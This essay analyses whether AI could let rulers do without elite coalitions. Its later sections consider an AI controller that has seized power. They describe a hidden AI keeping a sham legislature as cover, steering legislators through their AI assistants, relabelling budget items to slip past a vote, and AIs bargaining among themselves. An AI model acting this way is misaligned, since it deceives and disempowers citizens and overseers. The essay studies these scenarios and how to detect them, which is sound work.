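Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when AI supplies a ruler's revenue, because oil also gives the ruler money that citizens didn't earn. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, predicts that governments will lose their incentive to look after citizens once most revenue comes from AI instead of wages. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as existing examples and states that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

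The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over US$8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled for decades by one autocrat who took power in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small entourage kept most of the money. Because of oil, neither ruler depended on taxpayers, but Oman's sultan still faced people who could fight him. Eibl and Hertog think rulers with oil share the revenue widely when they face a credible threat of revolt.

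Oil states also keep elite coalitions. Kulveit and colleagues note that their rulers use oil money to keep the loyalty of social elites and the military. Kuwait's emirs had plenty of oil money and still gave ministries to political groups whose votes they wanted. Knutsen and colleagues report that the aristocracy is about as common in support coalitions in the Middle East and North Africa as it was in the nineteenth century.

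Independence from taxpayers therefore doesn't end a ruler's need for elites, though it can change which elites matter and how much everybody else gets. But oil replaces only tax revenue, while AI might eventually guard palaces and run ministries as well. The comparison with oil is good evidence that a new source of revenue isn't enough to free a ruler from elites, but it is little evidence about a ruler who has also automated the army.

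Von Knebel suggests that the most stable autocracies after automation may be those that keep providing services, as the Gulf monarchies do, because they would retain some popular support. That seems plausible, since services might cost very little in a highly automated economy. But, as with Saudi Arabia's public jobs, the recipients couldn't stop the ruler from taking the services away.

### What AI can replace so far

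AI could most plausibly replace elites as a source of expertise. By late 2026, AI agents can do much of the work of programmers, analysts and clerks. Von Knebel calls human talent a key bottleneck in developing AI, but his evidence is from 2020 and 2023, and AI has since taken over a good deal of AI development too.

Officials can delay a ruler's orders, leak them or interpret them in their own way. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", don't build up independent power bases or refuse on grounds of conscience, though that is a large condition. Officials may also matter less for their technical knowledge than for their followers. A provincial party secretary matters to a ruler mostly because thousands of people owe him their jobs, and software that writes better reports doesn't change that. To do without him, the ruler would have to replace those people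 or win them over.

#### Force

The biggest gap in the argument is that armies and police forces still consist mostly of people. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, accepts that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but argues that surveillance does not amount to enforcement. A system may identify everyone planning a demonstration, but people still have to arrest them, and the people a ruler sends can shirk, disobey or change sides.

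Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which security forces limit a government. They can overthrow it, or stand by while others do, if it treats them or their families too badly. Individual soldiers, and sometimes a whole army, can also refuse an order, as Ukraine's army did when President Kravchuk wanted to close parliament. Machines that could carry out such orders without willing operators would remove this limit.

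Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace military personnel entirely in the near term. The two sources he cites for this are from 2010 and 2014, so they are poor evidence about the 2030s. He also mentions a prediction that autonomous weapons will spread to non-state groups within about twenty years. A ruler might then fear the army less but these groups more, and might have to keep making concessions to them.

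Partial automation could help or hurt a ruler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 guards protect the capital and a coup succeeds if 30 per cent of them join it. Plotters need 3,000 people, and one of them will probably reveal the plot. If machines allow 200 guards to do the same job, the plotters need only 60. The ruler can pay 200 people lavishly and watch them closely, but each of them is now much more dangerous. The ruler still seems to need an elite coalition, though a smaller and better paid one.

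The transition to automated forces could be dangerous for a ruler even if he would be safe once it is complete. A general who expects machines to replace his units in five years has a reason to act against the ruler while he still commands them. This is the commitment problem again, but with a deadline that officers can see. The ruler might avoid it by automating slowly, by automating the most loyal units first, or by giving commanders something that keeps its value after they have lost their troops.

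#### Chips, power and repairs

AI depends on data centres, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians. Robots can do some of the work involved, but people still do most of it. A handful of factories, mostly in East Asia, make the most advanced chips.

Most autocrats would therefore have to get their AI, or at least its hardware, from abroad. They might depend less on their generals and more on a foreign government or company. A foreign supplier is less likely than a general to want the ruler's job, but it can still demand changes in policy, as Washington did in Kuwait. The argument that AI would end a ruler's need for an elite coalition applies mainly to the few governments that control a large part of the supply chain themselves.

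### Would the people who run the computers become the new elite?

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks the old question of who guards the guardians will become one of who controls those who control the AI. If a few companies supply most of a country's skilled work, they could withhold it from a government they disliked, much as workers do in a general strike. A company that could switch off a ruler's police force would have more leverage than most generals have had. Carvalho considers withholding work this way unlikely but very harmful, and he also expects governments to draw such companies into the security state.

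But a supplier with something important to withhold is powerful only if the ruler can't quickly get the same thing elsewhere. Carvalho agrees that his scenario depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading companies. A ruler who could choose among several similar systems, or who had a working copy on government computers, wouldn't have to give in to any one supplier. Engineers may also lose their leverage soon after they get it, if AI learns to maintain itself.

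Some early evidence comes from China. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about his book on repression, Kaire (2026) says that new sources of wealth let a leader bring in new allies and so weaken the established ones. Xi Jinping has centralised control of AI, and one of his closest allies heads the Party commission that oversees science and technology. The state has promoted AI companies that share his priorities and disciplined entrepreneurs who are more independent. If the new companies owe their success to Xi, they could become an alternative base of support for him. Kaire says that nobody knows yet how far this goes.

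On this account, AI changes the elite coalition but doesn't abolish it. The ruler still has allies, but they are newer, depend on him more, and have less reason to trust one another. This would make it hard for them to restrain him.

Established elites may also resist. Kaire argues that leaders who face strong elites have to compensate them for reforms that let in newcomers, often by repressing the opposition. Mexico's presidents did this while opening up the economy. This part of his argument isn't about AI, but a ruler with powerful generals and a booming AI industry could well face the same problem.

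#### Can the ruler trust the AI?

A ruler who replaces human allies with AI also loses a safeguard against the AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that people who use AI to take power have to trust it, and can't easily also use humans to keep it under control. Even a general who dislikes the ruler may help shut down a dangerous AI, and a ruler who has replaced the generals loses that help.

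On the binding view, the AI would become the ally whose defection could bring the ruler down. The ruler couldn't buy its loyalty with money or land, and might not be able to tell whether it was loyal. Anyone who had secretly altered its instructions could also bring the ruler down. Methods for aligning and monitoring AI systems are still imperfect, so the assumption that the AI would reliably obey is a guess about future engineering. If that assumption is wrong, an AI controller may eventually replace the human ruler.

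### If the AI rules for itself

An AI controller wouldn't need somebody loyal to run it, so two of the human ruler's difficulties would largely disappear. But a controller made up of several systems might face a new one. If each system ran something essential, such as the power grid or the weapons, each could withhold it from the others. The systems would then be an elite coalition themselves, with the usual commitment problems, unless they could check one another's intentions in ways human allies can't. Nobody has evidence about this.

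An AI controller would still depend on people for physical work until robots could mine, build and repair nearly everything. These people would be a large number of workers, not necessarily an elite. The controller could replace any one electrician but not all of them at once, so electricians would have leverage only if they could act together, which surveillance would make hard. People who could organise them might matter to the controller for a while, as union leaders or local notables matter to human rulers now.

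*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a single AI that pursued human welfare, with no competitors and no hidden aims, could find it rational to leave people with formal authority but no real power, because people who can override a plan make it harder to carry out. Kulveit and colleagues predict the same outcome from competition among many AI systems, so the two arguments are independent. The argument in *The Veto Variable* presumably fails if the AI's idea of welfare includes people having a real say, because the AI would then count the loss of that say as a harm.

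### Which parts are strong?

The best-supported premise is that rulers share power when others can hurt them by refusing to cooperate. Two centuries of cases support it, although they rarely show that need was the only reason rulers shared power. The claim that AI can replace experts and officials is also fairly strong, since it is already partly true. The claim about money is plausible, but oil states show that money alone doesn't achieve much.

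The conclusion depends on the claims about force and obedience, which are conjecture. No ruler has yet automated enough of an army to ignore its officers, and nobody has shown how a ruler could trust an AI with that much power. It is also unclear whether the people who run the computers would become a lasting elite, and the answer may differ between a country that makes its own chips and one that buys them.

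Even if all the premises hold, the result need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself show that people have lost control for good, and that anyone who claims they have must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. A ruler with automated forces might still die without a clear heir, lose a foreign supplier or fall out with the engineers.

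An early sign that AI was ending rulers' need for an elite coalition would be a change in how they treat the people who guard them. Autocrats have usually paid their security chiefs well, moved them around or set them against one another, because they couldn't do without them. If a ruler automated the chiefs' units and cut their budgets without compensating the chiefs, and met no resistance, that would be much better evidence than any advance in surveillance.

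## What a legislature could still do for an AI controller

Suppose a ruler automated the guards, met no resistance and later lost control of the machines. An AI controller now holds power, no human group can remove it, and the country still has an elected human assembly. Writers on AI takeover seldom mention legislatures, so any account of what the controller would do with this one is mostly inferred from theories about human rulers.

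What a legislature could do for an AI controller depends largely on whether people know the AI is in charge. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn 2017) summarises twelve futures from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, a "Benevolent Dictator" openly runs society and enforces strict rules. In another, a "Protector God" intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. An assembly might be ceremonial under the Benevolent Dictator, while the Protector God might use one to help conceal its control.

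People may be able to hurt a controller even if they can't remove it. If it still needs electricians, for example, a strike could do it considerable harm.

### Which functions need somebody who can hurt the ruler?

A legislature could not make this controller keep its promises. In Boix and Svolik's model, regular meetings keep a ruler honest only if a revolt might succeed. No revolt could succeed against this controller, so it would lose nothing by breaking a promise. Meetings would give the members an accurate account of what it had taken from them, but no way to respond. Myerson's court would fail for the same reason, since the captains could all agree that the leader had cheated and still be unable to do anything.

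An AI controller would also have much less reason to buy off opponents, who would stay quiet without concessions if a rebellion had no chance of success. But Gandhi and Przeworski identified a second reason for rulers to make concessions: people may work harder under policies they like. That reason lasts as long as the controller has a use for human work. Even a hopeless revolt can do damage, so a concession may take fewer resources than policing an angry city. The controller could make either kind of concession without a legislature. Elections help a human ruler find out which local figures people follow, but a controller that could read most people's messages could probably work this out and make its offers directly.

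Displaying strength is useful only if someone might otherwise resist. People who overestimate their chances may revolt against an AI controller they can't beat, so it would avoid some revolts by showing them how strong it is. A demonstration of its weapons would do this better than a unanimous vote in the legislature.

A hidden controller needs the opposite display, an assembly that seems to govern, with close votes and occasional defeats for the government. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a fictional CEO who secretly makes his company's AI systems loyal to him and gains power through persuasion instead of a coup. He ends up like a Japanese shogun, with the president as an emperor who has legal authority but no real power. Congress passes a disastrous law and retreats when he urges it to, and it may survive as a "fig leaf" far into the future. The ruler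 here is human, but a hidden AI would have the same motive to keep up the disguise for as long as people who discovered it could cause trouble. After that, it would need the disguise only if it wanted people to feel free.

Of a legislature's functions, settling disputes depends least on the ruler's weakness. It requires only a disagreement and a ruler who doesn't much mind who wins, and people will still disagree about where to build a road, how to divide water and what schools should teach. Some disputes that legislatures now handle under human rulers would vanish, because ministries run by copies of one AI wouldn't need a body like the Duma to fight over a tax bill. The controller could also decide the rest itself quickly. The best reason to leave them to an assembly is that the losers may accept a decision more readily from representatives they chose, which matters only if the controller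 cares whether they accept it.

### The dictator's dilemma when nobody can rebel

Whether a legislature could still gather information for an AI controller takes longer to answer. In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that officials had assembled in Bucharest, and was visibly shocked when it jeered. He was dead within four days. He is a textbook example of Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma, because fear had kept people from telling him what they thought.

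Gehlbach and colleagues turn this into a game:

1. Everyone sees a public signal, such as a rally. A popular ruler always gets a show of support. An unpopular one gets it with probability *h*, which rises with repression because frightened people pretend.
2. The ruler decides whether to mobilise the security forces. This is costly but guarantees survival.
3. The opposition decides whether to mount a challenge, which costs it *k*.
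4. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and hasn't mobilised.

If *a* is the chance that the ruler is popular before anyone sees the signal, then after a show of support

chance that the ruler is popular = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*)

This example uses invented values of *a* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.3, and sets the value of power at 1. In a mild regime where *h* is 0.2, a cheering crowd raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 77 per cent. A challenge would then have only a 23 per cent chance of success, too low to be worthwhile when *k* is 0.3, so the opposition stays at home and the ruler has no dilemma. In a harsher regime where *h* is 0.5, the same crowd raises the chance that the ruler is popular to only 57 per cent, so the opposition will challenge. If mobilising would use up half the value of office, the ruler does slightly better by gambling that the cheers are real,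 and loses power 43 per cent of the time.

A managed election improves a ruler's chance of survival. Suppose he arranges the election so that he always wins if he is popular and wins 57 per cent of the time if he isn't. A victory then makes the opposition 70 per cent sure that he is popular, which is just enough to deter it, and his chance of survival rises from 57 to 82 per cent. An elected assembly can therefore help a ruler even if its members never say anything useful. Gehlbach and colleagues think the technique is old, and cite the French parliamentary elections of 1863 under Napoleon III.

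All of this depends on the opposition having some chance of winning. If challenges always fail, nobody mounts one, and the ruler is safe even when ignorant of public opinion. The model already covers this case, which is equivalent to making mobilisation free. An AI controller that no one can remove would therefore not need to know what people think to survive.

An AI controller might also want to know what people think because it cares whether they are content. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, gives the example of the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent him every prize they had, and their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly. Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened. He cared about their opinion for its own sake, but his power kept him from learning it. Such a controller would have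 the same problem, however secure it was, if people were afraid to tell it they were unhappy.

Surveillance may not solve this. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026) gives three reasons why better AI won't let autocrats see everything. Dissidents are rare, so false alarms far outnumber correct ones. If one person in 10,000 is a threat and a system is 99 per cent accurate, scanning a million people will catch about 99 threats and flag about 10,000 innocent people. Citizens also adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, and local officials adjust the numbers to please their superiors.

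Anastasopoulos and Lian are writing about human autocrats who fear a backlash. An AI controller would escape much of this problem, because the innocent people it angered couldn't overthrow it and it might have no local officials. But people would still adapt their behaviour. Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that more repression leaves less useful information in the data from which AI learns. It is hard to say how far this would limit a much more capable system, which might judge people's opinions from behaviour they can't easily fake.

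An assembly probably wouldn't help the controller much in learning what people think, since its members are as easy to frighten as anyone else. They would speak frankly only if they trusted the controller not to punish them, and nobody could enforce a promise not to. The controller could earn their trust by leaving critics alone for many years, but by then people might answer surveys honestly too. An assembly can, however, add argument. Surveys may show that people want both lower taxes and better hospitals, whereas members have to choose between them and defend the choice. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could also do this without a legislature.

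### The case that nothing lasting remains

A sceptic could accept some of these uses and still expect the assembly to fade, because the alternatives will keep improving. Even human rulers have less public ways to learn what people think, and Vietnam's roads and health care improved after it abolished its district councils. An AI controller could presumably bypass a legislature far more easily than Vietnam's government could.

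An assembly could lose its power without anyone deciding to take it away. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes politicians who ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens can question a human official, but an AI's reasoning may be too complex for people to review, at least without the help of another AI. People would still vote, but even the politicians would no longer control the important decisions.

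A controller might slightly prefer to keep the assembly but never act on that preference. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing extremely small priorities, even ones that need few resources, because each takes some effort to arrange. It suggests that AIs might be better at this. A takeover might also leave nobody alive to serve in an assembly. The paper gives one writer's rough estimates that, if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people alive would be expected to die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent.

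### The case that something does

A controller that is still gaining power may need people to keep order for it. After conquering Mexico, the Spanish Crown lacked the officials to govern it, so it let private *encomenderos* collect taxes and labour in return for defending their districts and converting the population. The indigenous population then fell by around 90 per cent within a century, mostly through disease. This reduced both the danger of rebellion and the revenue encomenderos could use to resist the Crown. In *From Conquest to Centralization*, Garfias and Sellars (2017) found that royal officials replaced the encomenderos faster where the population had fallen further, and that the effect was stronger where the threat of rebellion had been high.

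By analogy, a controller might tolerate governors, police chiefs and legislators until it had enough robots to do without them. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might spare people partly to keep human allies during a transition. Such allies can be dangerous. The Spanish in Peru installed Manco Inca as a puppet ruler, but he escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed several columns of Spanish reinforcements. An assembly of 500 people who distrust one another may be a safer front for the controller than a single popular figurehead.

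The transition could outlast the need for it. Parts of Mexico stayed under the old system until the end of the colonial period, nearly three centuries after the conquest. A transition under an AI controller may be much shorter, though. *Tales of takeover in CCF world*, an essay about AI gaining power gradually, predicts that the interesting part will last three or four years, after which AIs would be too far beyond humans for such bargains to matter.

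Even a useless assembly might survive because closing it is more trouble than ignoring it. Closing it gives people a grievance and a date to remember, while leaving it open takes almost no resources. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humanity alive would take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, and one parliament would need a tiny fraction of that. This is a good reason to think a controller wouldn't bother to abolish the assembly, though the assembly might still decide nothing.

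*Tales of takeover in CCF world* gives three reasons why Native American nations still have some land and self-rule after losing their wars with settlers. Some settlers came to object on moral grounds. The survivors could still do enough damage that taking their last resources wasn't worthwhile. And other minorities had reason to defend their rights, for fear of being next. The second reason would stop applying as AIs grew stronger. The third needs other groups in a similar position, which might exist if there were several AIs.

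The moral reason for keeping a legislature is the most promising one under a single controller, which might value human self-government for its own sake. A sham parliament could satisfy a controller that cared only about whether people felt in control, but a controller that wanted them to have actual control would have to let them make decisions it thought were wrong.

Redwood Research considers it about 85 per cent likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else rewarded them for it. A reader who replied put the chance at 10 to 15 per cent at most. Keeping people alive is also a much smaller concession than obeying them. If the controller cared only slightly about self-government, it would probably let an assembly govern schools, parks and marriage law, but not electricity or computer chips.

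### Delegated power and shared power

An assembly's power over schools might be delegated or shared. It is *delegated* if the controller lets the assembly decide but can take the decision back at any time without loss, and *shared* if taking it back would leave the controller worse off. This follows the distinction Meng and colleagues draw between handing out spoils and giving the other side a means to defend them.

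They also give the example of the American South, where the Democratic Party controlled state governments from the 1890s to the 1960s, largely by keeping people from voting. Those governments couldn't defy the US Supreme Court without consequences, and in 1944 the court struck down primary elections that excluded Black voters. The court could limit them because the states were part of a larger country, whereas a controller with no rivals has no higher authority to limit it.

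An AI controller that no one can hurt can delegate power to an assembly but can't share it, even if the assembly wins every vote for a century. Delegated power still has value, since people living under it might be as free from day to day as citizens of a democracy. But their freedom would last only as long as the controller's values did, and they would have no say in whether those values changed.

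One possible exception, with no good parallel among human rulers, is that an AI might alter itself so that it could no longer overrule the assembly on certain matters. If the change were irreversible, power would be shared even though no human had gained a weapon. But the members would have to take this on trust unless they could inspect the system, and current methods of checking what an AI will do aren't nearly good enough. The controller might also have built a second system without the restriction.

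### Chambers among several AI systems

If the controller is several AI systems that cooperate, each may be able to hurt the others. A legislature could then serve its binding function again, this time among the AIs. *Tales of takeover in CCF world* describes a scenario in which AIs have such varied aims that they find it useful to keep markets, laws and something like democracy, and to pursue their goals legally alongside people. They would need a new voting rule, because an AI could create 100 million copies of itself to win a close election. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, put the chance of something like this working at about 5 per cent.

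One difficulty is that copies of the same model would probably have the same values. If between three and ten companies can train the largest models, there may be only three to ten factions, and they could negotiate treaties with each other, as countries do, without needing a parliament. People would have more room to bargain if the AIs that ran missile defence, factories and traffic all had different goals.

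AIs may not need to meet. A forum discussion, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly “nice”?*, mentions that they might reach binding agreements by handing decisions to code that each side has verified, or by merging their goals into one. The allies in Boix and Svolik's model need meetings to catch one another cheating, but systems that could read one another's code and accounts wouldn't. If they could hide things from each other, they might want regular meetings for much the same reasons as a junta. Those meetings would probably look more like Argentina's Legislative Advisory Commission than a parliament, with a few delegates from each system.

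None of this gives people a seat, which they would get only if some of the AIs wanted them there. A weak AI might defend the rights of humans because it feared losing its own, as in the Native American case. Two rival AIs could also conceivably leave a human assembly with a power that neither trusted the other to hold, such as the power to cut off electricity to both. The assembly would then share power with them, because each rival would have reason to stop the other from seizing the switch. This would last only while the rivals stayed roughly equal.

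A human legislature could be more useful earlier, while people and AIs still depend on each other. *Tales of takeover in CCF world* discusses an amnesty under which an AI that admitted to being misaligned would get a reward, such as its own data centre with free electricity. Kokotajlo's main worry was that people would break the deal. AIs have no legal rights, so they couldn't enforce it. This reverses the commitment problem, because humans are the stronger side and their promises lack credibility. A legislature could put the reward into law and set the money aside, which would probably be more convincing than a company's word. A law might also make a bargain between an AI and its owner more credible. But a law can do this only if the legislature still has enough power to make the owner obey.

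### A 500-seat assembly rejects a budget

In a hypothetical country with an elected assembly of 500 and a hidden AI controller, the government submits a budget that includes a large sum for data centres and power stations the controller wants. The assembly rejects the budget by 269 votes to 231.

What happens next depends first on the budget rules. If budgets lapse each year, as they did in England after 1688, a refusal leaves the government short of money. If the old budget simply continues, the controller loses only the new spending. It then has several options:

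- **Win a second vote.** It needs 20 members to switch. Their AI assistants could stress jobs to one member and flood defences to another. A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubts this part, since there is much more evidence that media can nudge large groups than that anyone can steer particular individuals.
- **Change the label.** Ministries could resubmit the money as five smaller items on water, transport and defence. If AI systems draft the bills and explain them to the members, few may notice.
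- **Go around the assembly.** Private companies that the controller influences could build the same data centres.
- **Give way.** It may not need the money badly, it may respect the vote, or it may think that a visible defeat is good cover.

It could also close the assembly, but that would reveal that somebody had the power to do so.

An observer who didn't know about the controller could reason as follows, with invented numbers throughout. At first she thinks it equally likely that the assembly decides and that a hidden controller does. She expects a real assembly to reject one budget in five. A controller would usually fix the votes beforehand, so she expects a rejection only one time in ten if there is one. The vote itself therefore raises her belief that the assembly decides from 50 to 67 per cent. What she sees over the next year changes it again:

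| What she sees | Chance if the assembly decides | Chance if a controller decides | Her belief that the assembly decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the data centres | 60% | 15% | 89% |
| The assembly reverses its vote | 30% | 45% | 57% |
| The vote stands, but somebody builds them anyway | 10% | 40% | 33% |

She learns little from the reversal, because ordinary governments also lobby members and win second votes. The most reassuring outcome, in which nobody builds the data centres, is also the easiest to fake, because a controller that knows she is watching may give them up to mislead her. If she thought it would give them up 60 per cent of the time instead of 15, seeing nobody build them would leave her belief at 67 per cent, the same as after the vote.

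She would also have to find out what somebody had built. An audit by AI systems that answered to the controller would be no use, so she would need people to visit sites and read electricity meters. Even if she became certain that the assembly wasn't in charge, she couldn't easily tell who was. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* notes that a human who rules through a loyal AI looks basically the same from outside as an AI that is using the human.

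A better test would be a vote that a controller would have strong reason to block. For example, the assembly might order every large data centre to shut down for a week and send people to check. If the centres kept running, the members would have strong evidence that somebody could overrule them. A shutdown would be much better evidence of the assembly's power than a rejected budget, but it wouldn't rule out a controller that could wait a week.
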